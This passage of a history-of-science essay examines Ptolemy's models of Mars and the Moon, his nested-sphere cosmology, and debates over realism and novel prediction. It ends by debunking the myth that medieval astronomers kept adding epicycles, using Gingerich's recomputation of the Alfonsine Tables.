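Díez and colleagues then ask which parts of Ptolemy's model Kepler kept. The average speed of C survives as the speed of Mars. Kepler also keeps the values of the epicycle's speed and radius, but assigns them to the Earth. In his theory, Mars circles the Sun instead of a point that circles the Earth. Díez and colleagues conclude that too little of the model survives to account for its predictions, which makes Ptolemy's success a problem for selective realism.

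A realist could reply that Ptolemy was nearly right about how Mars's position changes relative to the Earth, and that Kepler kept this part of his theory. Díez and colleagues reject a similar reply because observations already imply the relative positions, so any later theory that predicts as well must keep them. This seems hasty, because longitudes give the direction of Mars but not its distance, which is why the pin-and-slot device can reproduce the longitudes. Ptolemy's proportions for the distances were an additional claim that was nearly correct.

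The brightness of Mars supports the equant. In Ptolemy's model, Mars at opposition is 26.5 units away at apogee and 14.5 at perigee, which makes it about 3.3 times as bright at perigee. The real factor is nearly five, higher mainly because Mars is also closer to the Sun at perigee and so better lit. A plain eccentric of 12 units would give distances of 32.5 and 8.5 and a factor of nearly 15. The equant therefore improved the prediction of a quantity that Ptolemy did not use to derive it, and by that standard it was not ad hoc.

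Díez and colleagues also count brightness as a genuine prediction, arguing that nobody could have used it to build the model because the naked eye cannot see the difference between oppositions. But a fivefold difference is easy to see. The case for counting brightness as a prediction has to rest instead on Ptolemy's procedure, which uses longitudes and times.

They are more convincing when they warn that two theories may share no true content even if one can be converted into the other. They imagine an astronomer called Ptourier, who describes the planets with Fourier series, sums of regular oscillations that can reproduce any closed path. Someone could convert his series into Kepler's ellipses, but the series could have matched any other closed orbit just as well. Ptolemy's model of Mars has only one eccentricity and one epicycle, so it could not have matched every orbit.

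### A sphere that changes speed

The usual objection to the equant was physical. In the *Planetary Hypotheses* Ptolemy treated his devices as real things in the heavens, and Aristotle's followers held that a heavenly sphere turns uniformly about its own centre. For C to move steadily as seen from the equant, the sphere carrying it would have to turn at 0.47 degrees a day when C is at apogee and 0.58 at perigee, with nothing to speed it up or slow it down. Running the sphere's axis through the equant would not help, because C would then stay at a fixed distance from the equant instead of from the deferent's centre.

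Ptolemy did not answer this directly in the *Almagest*. Before presenting his models of the planets, he warns that some of his assumptions come from "continued trying-out and fitting" and not from an evident starting point. He argues that assumptions which agree with the phenomena "cannot have been discovered without some method and knowledge", even if it is hard to explain how they were discovered. When he comes to the equant, he says only that combining an epicycle with an eccentric "will not work so simply".

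This defends the equant by its results, which were good but don't explain how a sphere could move in this way. According to Diagonal Argument, many ancient astronomers regarded the equant as a kind of cheating but found it hard to give up. Ibn al-Shatir in the fourteenth century and Copernicus in the sixteenth replaced it with an extra epicycle, and most astronomers of Copernicus's day thought this was progress.

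## Ptolemy's Moon: correct positions and wrong distances

Ptolemy's theory of the Moon illustrates the usual warning about fitting models to data better than anything else in the *Almagest*. He added two devices to an older model to correct its longitudes. The longitudes became much more accurate, but one of the devices also made the Moon's distance in the model vary by a factor of nearly two, which the real distance plainly doesn't.

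### One epicycle

Hipparchus had used a single epicycle whose centre, C, moves on a deferent centred on the Earth. The Moon goes round the epicycle in the opposite direction to C, so it moves slowest when farthest from the Earth and fastest when nearest, but never backward. C goes round the Earth in 27.3 days, and the Moon goes round the epicycle in 27.6 days. The place on the ecliptic where the Moon moves fastest therefore shifts each month and makes a full circuit in about nine years. An eccentric with a fixed apogee, like the Sun's, could not produce this shift.

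In Ptolemy's version, the deferent has a radius of 60 units and the epicycle 5¼, so the Moon can be up to 5 degrees ahead of or behind C. He found the epicycle's size from lunar eclipses, which happen only at full Moon. The model works well at new and full Moon.

The simple model works badly at half Moon. Ptolemy compared it with Hipparchus's sightings and with his own, which he made with an instrument of nested graduated rings. There was little or no error when the half Moon was at the near or far side of the epicycle, and the error was greatest when the Moon was well off to one side. In February 139 Ptolemy found the Moon 7°40′ behind the epicycle's center, C, though the model's maximum was 5°1′. One of Hipparchus's sightings from Rhodes put it 7°40′ ahead. The model was therefore wrong by up to 2°39′, about five times the Moon's width. At half Moon, the epicycle seemed about 50% larger.

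### The crank

An epicycle can look larger because it has grown or because it has come closer. Ptolemy brought it closer, using an arrangement now called the crank:

1. The deferent shrinks to a radius of 49.7 units, and its centre, O, moves to a point 10.3 units from the Earth. C can then be as far away as 60 units or as near as 39.4.
2. O circles the Earth, moving westward by 12.2 degrees a day relative to the mean Sun. The deferent's far point goes round with it.
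3. C moves eastward by the same 12.2 degrees a day relative to the mean Sun, as seen from the Earth.
4. At new Moon, C is at the deferent's far point. A quarter of a month later each has moved 90 degrees in opposite directions, so C is at the deferent's near point. They meet again at full Moon.

At new and full Moon, C is still 60 units away, so nothing changes. At half Moon, C is 39.4 units away, so the epicycle of 5¼ units lets the Moon swing up to 7°40′ either side of C, as Ptolemy had observed. He had chosen the 10.3 units to produce this swing.

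Errors remained about midway between the quarters and new or full Moon. Until then, the Moon's place on the epicycle had been measured from the point farthest from the Earth. To correct the errors, Ptolemy measured it instead from the point farthest from N, which is as far from the Earth as O is, but on the opposite side. By his own figures, this shifts the predicted longitude by 1.1 degrees for one of Hipparchus's sightings and 1.4 for another. He calculated N's distance from the Earth using each sighting and got 10.30 and 10.33 units, against 10.32 for O. In the first sighting, an error of 5 arcminutes in the Moon's position would have changed the result by about 0.6, so the agreement looks too good, which adds to the doubts about his observations that arose with Mars. *From Eudoxus to Einstein* notes that the correction improved some longitudes and worsened others, and that Ptolemy tested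 it only at the midway points.

The extra swing at half Moon is real, and modern astronomers call it evection. According to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 9* (2025), it is the most important disturbance to the Moon's elliptical orbit, and the mean Sun appears in Ptolemy's model "with good reason", because the Sun's gravity causes evection. Ptolemy did not know the cause, but he had found a real connection between the Moon's motion and the Sun's position.

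### Half Moons that should look enormous

Ptolemy's model puts the Moon between 54 and 64 Earth radii away at new and full Moon, and between 34 and 44 at half Moon. Its greatest distance is 1.91 times its least (64.17 against 33.55 Earth radii). The real Moon stays between about 56 and 64 Earth radii away, a ratio of 1.14. The simple epicycle gives a ratio of 1.19, so the change that corrected the longitudes made a fairly good range of distances much worse.

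The Moon's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance. Ptolemy put the width at 31⅓ arcminutes when the Moon is farthest away, so his distances imply a width of 60 arcminutes when it is nearest. The Moon would reach that width only at a half Moon on the near side of the epicycle, but the error would be obvious every month. By his distances, full Moons would be 31 to 37 arcminutes wide and half Moons 46 to 60, so every half Moon would look wider than any full Moon. The Moon's actual width is between 29.4 and 33.5 arcminutes, whatever its phase.

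Measuring the Moon's apparent width takes very little equipment. Krisciunas (2010), in *Determining the Eccentricity of the Moon's Orbit without a Telescope*, describes sliding a piece of card with a 6 mm hole along a yardstick until the Moon just filled the hole. He calibrated the device on a disc of known size, and his 64 good measurements over 14 cycles of phases had a typical error of 0.7 arcminutes. The Moon's width varied by about 4 per cent either side of the average.

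His beginners did much worse, but their measurements were still good enough to refute the crank. On 22 February 2010, when the Moon was close to first quarter, his students made 34 measurements with a median of 31.35 arcminutes, exactly the true value, and a scatter of 4.1 arcminutes. That scatter would hide the real variation in the Moon's apparent size, but Ptolemy's model requires at least 46 arcminutes at first quarter, far above the students' median.

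### What Ptolemy said about it

Ptolemy doesn't mention the problem, though he did look for other side effects of the crank. C is not exactly at its farthest point at every eclipse, so he calculated how much this would disturb his eclipse theory and found errors of 2 to 4 arcminutes, too small to matter.

Ptolemy also had a suitable instrument, the dioptra, which was a rod about two metres long with a small block that slid along it until it just covered the Moon. He used it on the full Moon but decided that the readings were too uncertain to give an exact width, so he calculated the width from eclipses instead. He could also have used it on a half Moon, because the distance between the horns is the full diameter.

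The wrong distances are hard to defend by saying that Ptolemy meant the model only as a device for calculating positions. *From Eudoxus to Einstein* points out that this doesn't fit well with his later *Planetary Hypotheses*, where he treats his models as real and keeps the Moon between 33 and 64 Earth radii. It doesn't fit the *Almagest* very well either, since he uses the distances there to calculate parallax, the difference between the Moon's position among the stars as seen by an observer and as seen from the Earth's centre. This shift is larger when the Moon is nearer. For a Moon 30 degrees from the zenith, he gives a shift of 27 arcminutes at the greatest distance and 52 at the least. The real shift at that angle is never more than about 31.

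Near the horizon, Ptolemy's parallax correction could be too large by about 40 arcminutes, more than the width of the Moon, so his wrong distances made some positions wrong too. The crank gives good longitudes as seen from the Earth's centre. Ptolemy set it up using sightings at half Moon, and he chose times when parallax hardly affected the longitude.

Ptolemy needed one measured parallax to convert his units into Earth radii. In October 135, with the Moon not far from first quarter, he measured its distance from the zenith at Alexandria as 50°55′. His theory gave 49°48′ for an observer at the Earth's centre, so he took the difference, 67 arcminutes, as the parallax. The true parallax cannot have been more than about 48 arcminutes. His figure put the Moon 39¾ Earth radii away. The model's proportions then gave an average of 59 at new and full Moon, very close to the true average distance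 of 60, because the error in the parallax cancelled the error in the proportions. With a correct parallax, the same calculation would have put the full Moon at about 90 Earth radii, far outside Hipparchus's range of 62 to 73, and Ptolemy might have suspected that something was wrong.

### Who objected

Few people seem to have checked the Moon's width, or at least few of their results survive. Simplicius, a sixth-century commentator on Aristotle, reported that the Moon is sometimes eleven "finger-breadths" across and sometimes twelve when measured with an instrument. That is roughly the right variation, but he didn't name the observer or give the data.

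Levi ben Gerson (1288–1344) made the first known measurement to test Ptolemy's claim, using a pinhole camera and a graduated staff. He found the half Moon only slightly wider than the full Moon. In the fifteenth century the German astronomer Regiomontanus also doubted Ptolemy's range. Copernicus made the same objection in *De revolutionibus*. He also criticised Ptolemy for regulating the Moon's motion on the epicycle from N, which makes it uneven about the epicycle's centre. The translator of the *Almagest* imagines Ptolemy replying that this motion can still be computed with circles, "and this is all that is necessary". That reply might answer the objection about N, but it doesn't address the Moon's width.

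Astronomers in the Islamic world criticised the theory long before Copernicus, but mostly on other grounds. According to *La Nihāya al-sūl fī tashīh al-'usūl d'Ibn al-Šāṭir* (Penchèvre, 2017), they objected mainly to the eccentrics, the equant and the point N. Their objections concerned the physics of these devices.

### A second epicycle

Ibn al-Shatir, the timekeeper of the Umayyad Mosque in Damascus in the fourteenth century, made the epicycle effectively larger instead of bringing it closer to the Earth. *The Solar and Lunar Theory of Ibn ash-Shāṭir* (Roberts 1957) gives the deferent a radius of 60 units, with the Earth at its centre. The deferent carries an epicycle of radius 6.58, which carries a second epicycle of radius 1.42, which carries the Moon. The second epicycle turns twice a month relative to the Sun. At new and full Moon, the Moon is on its inner side, so the two radii subtract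 to 5.17. At half Moon they add up to 8.

An epicycle with a radius of 8 units at a distance of 60 looks as large as one with a radius of 5¼ at 39.4, so it gives longitudes at half Moon as good as Ptolemy's. But the Moon's distance then varies only between 52 and 68 units.

Copernicus's lunar model is the same as Ibn al-Shatir's apart from trivial differences in the numbers. Roberts found no evidence that anyone had translated Ibn al-Shatir into Latin, and left open whether Copernicus knew of his work. *Where Did Copernicus Obtain the Tools to Build His Heliocentric Model?* (2017) points out that Copernicus also used two other geometrical devices from Islamic astronomers, which makes coincidence less likely.

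The table compares the models with the real Moon.

| Model | Greatest swing at new and full Moon | Greatest swing at half Moon | Farthest distance divided by nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epicycle | 5°1′ | 5°1′ | 1.19 |
| Ptolemy's crank | 5°1′ | 7°40′ | 1.91 |
| Ibn al-Shatir and Copernicus | 4°56′ | 7°40′ | 1.31 |
| The Moon | about 5° | about 7½° | 1.14 |

Ptolemy couldn't have learned from longitudes which way to make the epicycle look larger, since both ways give the same swing. Measuring the width of the half Moon would have settled the question. A model tuned to one quantity can be badly wrong about another, even one that anybody can check. Ptolemy had also tuned the equant to longitudes, and that improved the distances of Mars, so his success with longitudes didn't show whether the distances were right. The crank had a testable consequence, so it wasn't ad hoc in the sense used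 earlier. It failed the test, but astronomers kept using it for more than a thousand years.

Ibn al-Shatir may not have been trying to correct Ptolemy's error about the Moon's apparent width. Krisciunas includes him among the astronomers who commented on how much the width varies, but Roberts, whose article Krisciunas cites, calculated the extremes of 29 and 38 arcminutes himself. The manuscript gives only an average width. The biographical article *Ibn al-Shāṭir, 'Alā' al-Dīn Abu'l-Ḥasan 'Alī Ibn Ibrāhīm* describes his motive as aesthetic: he wanted to build everything from uniform circular motions. His model of the Sun supports this, since it makes the Sun's width vary from about 30 to 37 arcminutes. The real variation is about 3 per cent, and Ptolemy's simple eccentric was closer to it. Ibn al-Shatir's motive remains uncertain because his book of observations is lost.

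Copernicus did compare the Moon's apparent width with his model. He gave a range of 30 to 35⅔ arcminutes, which matches his distances for new and full Moon. At half Moon, the same model gives about 29 to 38 arcminutes, and the upper end is still too large.

This remaining error arises because an epicycle that swings the Moon sideways by a certain fraction of its distance also moves it nearer and farther by the same fraction. At half Moon that fraction is 8 parts in 60, or 13 per cent. The real Moon's distance varies by only half as much, about 6.6 per cent. Ptolemy's model of Mars gets this proportion right, because the deferent's centre is halfway between the Earth and the equant. Ibn al-Shatir's planetary models get the same proportion from epicycles alone, but he didn't use that arrangement for the Moon.

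## The nested spheres and the question whether Ptolemy meant to explain

Ptolemy's wrong distances for the Moon count against him only if he meant his models to show where the Moon is in space. Many historians have thought that Greek astronomers wanted only longitudes, in which case they could ignore the distances. The best evidence about Ptolemy's view is the *Planetary Hypotheses*, a late work in which he describes the solid bodies that carry the planets and calculates the size of the universe.

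### Shells inside shells

In the *Almagest*, a planet's circles are lines in a diagram. In the *Planetary Hypotheses* they become bodies made of aether. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 15* (2025) describes the arrangement for every planet except Mercury:

- The planet is embedded in a solid ball, which turns and so moves the planet around its epicycle.
- A hollow shell surrounds the ball and keeps the deferent from passing its own rotation on to it.
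- Both sit inside a thick, off-centre shell, the deferent, which carries them around the Earth.
- Two more pieces fill the space inside and outside the deferent, so that the whole system has an inner and an outer surface centred on the Earth.

The inner surface of each planet's sphere lies at the planet's least distance from the Earth and the outer surface at its greatest, so one planet's system can fit exactly inside the next.

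Ptolemy also proposed a version with belts in place of full shells. The planets never stray far from the ecliptic, so each one needs only a belt cut from its shells, and loose aether can fill the rest. He counted 41 bodies with full shells and 29 with belts, although neither total quite agrees with his own models of the Sun and Moon. He preferred the belts because they avoided unnecessary parts. Hullmeine (2024), in *Ptolemy’s Cosmology in Greek and Arabic*, points out that Ptolemy nevertheless described every planet both ways, because the two versions produce the same motions and mathematics cannot show which is correct.

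Aristotle had joined each sphere to the next at its poles, so he needed extra spheres to stop one planet's motion from reaching the planet below. Ptolemy rejected the poles. If they were made of aether, nothing would distinguish them from the rest of the sphere, and if they were made of something else, they could not stay in the heavens. He held instead that each planet has a soul and moves its own shells, much as a bird's heart moves its limbs.

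### From the Moon to Saturn

As with the Sun, longitudes fix the proportions of a planet's circles but not their size. The Greeks could not measure the planets' parallax, as Rhodes Mill's *Ptolemy’s cosmos, to scale* points out, so Ptolemy needed further assumptions to find the sizes. Hullmeine identifies two such assumptions, that the proportions in the models are the real ones and that the heavens contain no empty space. Ptolemy defended the second by saying that "it is not conceivable that there be in Nature a vacuum".

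With these assumptions, each planet's least distance equals the greatest distance of the body below it. The Moon's greatest distance is 64 Earth radii, so Mercury's least distance is 64. The ratio of Mercury's least to greatest distance is 34 to 88, which puts its greatest distance at 166. For Venus the ratio is 16 to 104, which gives 1,079. Ptolemy already had distances for the Sun, and he started again from its greatest distance to calculate the distances of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.

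The table gives his distances in Earth radii. The last column gives the real proportions, from modern orbits.

| Body | Least distance | Greatest distance | Greatest divided by least | Real proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 33 | 64 | 1.9 | 1.14 |
| Mercury | 64 | 166 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Venus | 166 | 1,079 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Sun | 1,160 | 1,260 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Mars | 1,260 | 8,820 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
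| Jupiter | 8,820 | 14,187 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Saturn | 14,187 | 19,865 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Ptolemy's arithmetic is out by a unit or two for Jupiter and Saturn, which doesn't matter. The proportions for all five planets are very good, but the distances are far too small. Saturn's greatest distance is about 260,000 Earth radii, 13 times Ptolemy's figure. He added that any gaps between the shells would make the distances larger than the ones he gave, so his figures are correct as minimum distances for every planet.

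### The match at the Sun

Ptolemy calculated the Sun's distance in the *Almagest* without using Mercury or Venus. His nested shells put Venus's greatest distance at 1,079 Earth radii, within 7 per cent of the Sun's least distance, 1,160. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both numbers were easy to shift.

He found the Sun's distance from lunar eclipses, in which the Moon passes through the Earth's shadow. The geometry in *The Ptolemaic universe* reduces to a short rule when the Sun and Moon look equally wide. Measured in Earth radii, the radius of the Moon plus the radius of the shadow where the Moon crosses it equals

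1 + (Moon's distance / Sun's distance).

Ptolemy put the Moon 64⅙ Earth radii away, with an apparent width of 31⅓ arcminutes, and took the Earth's shadow at that distance to be 2⅗ times as wide as the Moon. In Earth radii, the Moon's radius is then 0.292 and the shadow's is 0.760, which add up to about 1.053. Subtracting the Earth's own radius leaves 0.053. Dividing 64⅙ by 0.053 gives about 1,210 Earth radii, which he took as the Sun's average distance.

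The Sun's calculated distance is very sensitive to that small remainder. If the Moon were 31 arcminutes wide instead of 31⅓, the same calculation would put the Sun more than 1,500 Earth radii away. With the Moon's real minimum width of 29.4 arcminutes, the sum falls below 1 and the method gives no distance.

Ptolemy remarked that slightly increasing the Moon's distance would reduce the Sun's and make it agree with that of Venus. By the rule above, an increase of less than half a per cent is enough. Gardner, in *Realism and Instrumentalism in Pre-Newtonian Astronomy*, calls this "ad hoc fiddling with parameters" and considers the agreement a weak constraint.

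The chain of shells was no more secure. The *Almagest* gives somewhat different proportions for Mercury, 33 to 91½. With those and its unrounded figures for Venus, the chain would reach about 1,190, overshooting the Sun's least distance. Ptolemy argued that Mars could not fit into the gap between Venus and the Sun, but putting Mars in place of Venus would have given a better fit, since 166 × 7 is 1,162. The match added little to his other reasons for putting Venus there. According to Hullmeine, Ptolemy called the order and distances only the "most likely" account, because they rested partly on physics, which he ranked below mathematics.

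### Only to save the phenomena?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem published *To Save the Phenomena* in 1908. According to *Duhem, the Arabs, and the history of cosmology*, most readers have taken him to say that the major Greek astronomers were instrumentalists, who treated their models as mathematical devices and not as claims about the heavens. He contrasted them with Arab astronomers, who in his view naively insisted that the models were real.

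The best-known statement of the instrumentalist position came long after Ptolemy. Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran theologian who oversaw the printing of *De revolutionibus* in 1543, wrote in an unsigned preface that the book's hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable" as long as the calculations agreed with the observations. Many readers assumed Copernicus had written the preface until Kepler publicly named Osiander in 1609.

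Osiander's example was the epicycle of Venus. He said that, taken literally, it makes the planet look more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, which no one had ever seen. The apparent width of Venus actually varies by a factor of more than six, but the naked eye cannot make out its disc, and its phases hide most of the change in brightness. Osiander's argument against taking the model literally was therefore wrong, although few people in 1543 could have known it.

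Duhem's reading has support in Ptolemy's own work. Ptolemy proved that an eccentric and an epicycle give the same positions for the Sun, and chose the simpler one. Gardner thinks this choice makes sense only if the two hypotheses make the same claim, which must then be about angles alone. Gardner also cites a passage of the *Planetary Hypotheses* in which Ptolemy admits that he cannot account for all the motions together, only for each by its own hypothesis. The lunar model also supports this reading, because it implies that the half Moon looks nearly twice as wide as it actually does, which Ptolemy can hardly have believed.

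Later writers were more explicit. Proclus, a fifth-century philosopher, argued that epicycles, eccentrics and concentric spheres all lead to the same appearances, so humans cannot know which are real. Averroes, writing in twelfth-century Muslim Spain, complained that the astronomy of his day "fits calculation but does not agree with what is".

The historian Geoffrey Lloyd tested this reading against the ancient texts in *Saving the appearances* (1978). Proclus gives it little support. Gardner, following Lloyd, reports that Proclus was dissatisfied with models that were only contrived, because things that don't exist in nature cannot cause physical motions. Averroes wanted a new astronomy founded on physics. Both men thought Ptolemy's models were untrue and considered this a defect.

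Lloyd also pointed to the physical arguments in the *Almagest*, where Ptolemy reasons from the nature of aether and the heavenly bodies. In another passage often cited in this debate, Geminus, a Greek writer of about the first century BC, leaves causes to the natural philosopher and quantities to the astronomer. But Hullmeine notes that Geminus also requires the astronomer to take his first principles from physics, which would be pointless if the truth of the models didn't matter.

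The simpler model of the Sun is also less of a problem than Gardner suggests. According to Hullmeine, Ptolemy called it the "more reasonable" choice, and he seems to have used such language when he was relying on premises from outside mathematics, such as the principle of simplicity, rather than on observation or geometry. That suggests he thought one of the two arrangements was real and was giving his best guess about which.

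Gardner concludes that Ptolemy's attitude was ambivalent, or at least that the evidence is. This is fair for the *Almagest* but too cautious for the *Planetary Hypotheses*, which describes shells, loose aether and souls that are not needed to calculate a longitude. Even Duhem changed his view considerably from 1913 onward, and recognised that many Greeks had subordinated mathematical astronomy to physics.

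### Prediction without a picture

Babylonian astronomy was purely predictive. Between about 500 and 300 BC, by Gardner's dating, Babylonian astronomers developed arithmetical methods for forecasting new moons, eclipses and other events. Their main technique was to repeatedly add or subtract a fixed amount until a quantity reached a limit, then reverse direction.

In one of their schemes for the Sun's uneven motion, the distance the Sun covers in a month rises or falls by 0.3 degrees from one month to the next, between a minimum of about 28.18 degrees and a maximum of about 30.03. If a step would pass a limit, the person calculating applies the excess in the opposite direction. A full cycle crosses the 1.855-degree range twice, so it takes 2 × 1.855 / 0.3, or 12.37 months, which is one year.

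Hipparchus's eccentric describes the same unevenness, but it also implies that the Sun is farther away when it moves slowly and should then look slightly smaller. The Babylonian numbers imply nothing about the Sun's distance, and no surviving tablet connects them with a geometrical picture of the universe, although, as Gardner says, one may have existed and been lost.

In their history *The Fabric of the Heavens*, Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield say that the Babylonians made eclipses and backward motions predictable but "no more intelligible than before", a passage quoted on the website Science 2.0. The Babylonians' numbers would have fit equally well with any idea of what the planets were. The Science 2.0 article applies the point to genomics, where a model may predict disease from genes without showing how the genes cause it.

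According to Steele (2025), in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*, specialists all regard Babylonian astronomy as science, while some non-specialists think that science began with the Greeks. Much of the disagreement is about whether the Babylonians had theories or merely fitted numbers to data. The Sun scheme seems to fall between the two. It does more than record past observations, because a few fixed numbers generate forecasts for any month. But it could be checked only against the kind of quantity it was made to forecast.

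Ptolemy's models could be wrong in more ways than a Babylonian-style table, and sometimes they were. His lunar model gave the wrong apparent width for the half Moon, an error that could not arise in a table listing only the Moon's longitudes.

### Did the theory predict anything new?

Carman and Díez (2015), in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?*, claim that Ptolemy's astronomy successfully predicted several facts that had played no part in building it. They argue against selective realism, the view described earlier that such successes come from parts of a theory that are approximately true and that later theories keep. They say Ptolemy's successes came from hypotheses that astronomers later abandoned.

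Díez and colleagues restated in 2022 the prediction that Mars brightens during its backward motion. They argue that Ptolemy decided which way the planet turns on its epicycle from changes in its speed, and that the brightening followed from that choice. For Mars he had no real alternative, as explained earlier, but for Jupiter and Saturn he did. An epicycle turning the other way could carry them backward on its far side, where they would be faintest. They are brightest near opposition, when they move backward, as Ptolemy's choice implies.

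Scholars dispute whether these predictions were new. Carman and Díez say the historical records support them. Gardner, relying on the historian Olaf Pedersen, says Ptolemy based his planetary models partly on the assumption that planets are brightest when they move backward. If so, that brightness cannot count as a prediction of the models.

*The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment* (Alai 2021) does not discuss Ptolemy, but its requirement that a prediction be risky bears on the case. Even a false theory can easily get a vague prediction right. Mars could only have become brighter, become fainter or stayed the same during its loops, so the model's success in predicting that it brightens is not very surprising. The predicted amount, a factor of about 24, was much riskier, but no Greek could measure it.

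Alai also requires that a prediction supports a hypothesis only if no weaker part of the hypothesis would give the same prediction. Suppose Newton had said that a demigod inside each body exerts the force of gravity. The planets would move just as he predicted, but their motions would not be evidence for demigods. Similarly, predicting that Mars brightens at opposition requires only that its distance from the Earth shrinks then, whichever of the two is moving. A selective realist can therefore say that the prediction did not depend on the Earth being at rest.

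Díez and colleagues insist that realists must identify the parts responsible for a theory's success as someone in Ptolemy's time would have done. Otherwise, realists could credit whatever survived. Alai thinks hindsight is legitimate, because critics also use it when they call the old theories false. For Mars, anyone who knew of Aristarchus's proposal could have seen without hindsight that the distance between the Earth and Mars might change in the same way if the Earth moved.

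Another objection is that Ptolemy's successes were too few for his astronomy to count as a mature science. Díez and colleagues reply that the successes were numerous and varied enough, and that even Duhem treated the astronomy as mature. But any assessment should also count the failures. The same geometry predicted the wrong width for the half Moon and, with the shells added, put Saturn 13 times too close. The phases of Venus, later seen by telescope, were another failure.

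### Explanation by ancient standards

Of the three senses of "explain" used here, Ptolemy's contemporaries argued most about naming a physical cause. Ptolemy named the planets' souls and shells as causes, and souls were respectable causes in Greek thought about the heavens. Sosigenes, an Aristotelian of the second century, still objected to eccentrics and epicycles because he thought every heavenly body ought to circle the centre of the universe. But he also complained that the concentric spheres of Eudoxus's followers did not account for what astronomers observed. No system of the time both followed Aristotle's physics and predicted where Mars would be.

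Souls are weak as causes because they are compatible with any motion. A planet that chooses its own course could just as well have moved in a square, so its soul doesn't explain the equant or the size of an epicycle.

Ptolemy unified the heavens only in part. The shells gave all the planets one structure and one scale, which the *Almagest* had not done. But in Gardner's quotation from the *Planetary Hypotheses*, Ptolemy says that the heavenly bodies "have no relation to each other". That makes it harder to understand why the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all keep in step with the Sun.

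Of the senses of explanation, Ptolemy did best at independent success, though mostly without knowing it. The Greeks could see that Mars brightens when his model predicts, but they had no way to learn that his proportions were nearly right for all five planets. The check that did impress him, the distance of the Sun, was very weak evidence.

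## The epicycles that were supposedly added later

Every circle described so far was either Ptolemy's own or a direct replacement for one of his. Historians have searched the tables that astronomers used over the next fourteen centuries and have not found the extra epicycles described in the usual story. In that story, which is mostly about this later period, astronomers kept adding epicycles until Copernicus got rid of them all.

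### How the story spread

The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich collected versions of the story. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), he credits the historian Robert Palter with naming the "80-34 syndrome", the claim that Ptolemy's system needed 80 circles and Copernicus's only 34. Palter traced the claim back as far as Arthur Berry's *A Short History of Astronomy* (1898).

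In a later version of the story, the astronomer Gérard de Vaucouleurs wrote in 1957 that better observations had revealed more and more irregularities, which required "an ever-increasing number of superimposed circles". The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* claimed that each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century, a total of 200 to 300 for the five planets.

The most influential version came from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists abandon a basic theory only after a crisis, in which it keeps failing at problems it was supposed to solve. Copernicus was his first full example. Kuhn called the state of Ptolemaic astronomy before Copernicus a "scandal". Astronomers could always remove a particular discrepancy by adjusting the circles, he wrote, but the system's complexity was "increasing far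 more rapidly than its accuracy", and an error corrected in one place tended to reappear in another.

Physicists turned the story into a joke about themselves. A letter in *Physics Today* imagined the journals of four centuries ago full of papers like "A ten epicycle fit to the orbit of Mars". Gingerich wrote in Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* that hardly a year passes without some author in a physics or astrophysics journal worrying that a theory has too many epicycles. He called the story "complete nonsense" as history. It was still common enough in 2017 that he gave a lecture against it, titled *The Greatest Myth in the History of Astronomy*.

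In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao repeated the story in Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, while discussing how scientists might recognise good ideas among the many AI can now generate. Tao said a millennium of "increasingly complicated ad hoc fixes" had made the Earth-centred theory more and more accurate. The *Britannica* had also described additions to the theory, but said they brought no satisfactory improvement.

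### Recomputing the Alfonsine Tables

If astronomers had added circles to Ptolemy's model, the planetary tables they computed from it should reflect them. The obvious ones to check are the Alfonsine Tables, which European astronomers relied on until the middle of the sixteenth century.

The tables are named after Alfonso X, who ruled Castile from 1252 to 1284. *Alfonso X* (Samsó, 2007) describes the king's efforts to recover Arabic astronomy, especially that of Muslim Spain, by having it translated into Spanish. The tables survive in a Latin version known as the Parisian Alfonsine Tables. *Ibn Isḥāq and the Alfonsine Tables* (Samsó, 2019) argues that they drew on tables in the tradition of Ibn Isḥāq, a Tunisian astronomer active around 1200. The Latin version matters here, whatever Alfonso's own astronomers wrote, because Europeans used it for their calculations.

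Gingerich recomputed the tables and found that for each of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn they use an eccentric deferent, an equant and one epicycle, as the *Almagest* does. Nearly all the parameters are Ptolemy's too. The main change is in how the tables treat the slow drift of the stars, which doesn't involve epicycles.

He then used a computer to generate the planets' positions from the tables for every day of three centuries. He compared the results with the ephemerides, or printed lists of predicted positions, of the Tübingen mathematician Johannes Stoeffler (1452–1531). Stoeffler's ephemerides were the most successful of their day, and his last set ran to 1551. His positions matched the recomputed ones so closely that Gingerich concluded Stoeffler had used Ptolemy's unembellished system, through the Alfonsine Tables.

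This is a demanding test, because even a small extra epicycle would noticeably change the predictions. One with a radius of 1 unit, on a deferent of 60, could shift Mars by 2 to 4 degrees at opposition. Ephemerides also have distinctive patterns of error, which Gingerich compares to fingerprints. He plotted the errors in sixteenth-century predictions, measured against modern calculations, and found one pattern in those based on the Alfonsine Tables and another in those based on Copernicus's parameters. Stoeffler also had good reason to use a more accurate scheme if one was available, since astronomers bought his books for the predictions.

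The test shows only what Stoeffler and the compilers of the Alfonsine Tables did, and someone else could have proposed extra circles that they ignored. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. The historian James Evans, quoted in Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 14*, says that almost everywhere in the Islamic and Christian worlds, astronomers went on computing planetary positions from standard Ptolemaic models. Dreyer's *History of the Planetary Systems* (1906) says of the five planets in Arabic astronomy that "very few attempts were made to improve the work of Ptolemy". Kuhn cites two chapters of a reprint of Dreyer's book for his claim about growing complexity, and this sentence is in the first of them.

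### Too few observations, and too little refitting

Gingerich also cites a tract from 1464 in which Regiomontanus, the leading astronomer of his time, listed the mistakes in a standard medieval textbook on the planets. The tract gives the impression that Europeans had only just become able to understand Ptolemy again and could hardly improve on him. Gingerich adds that almost no recorded European observations survive from before 1450. Without new data, astronomers had little reason to add a circle.

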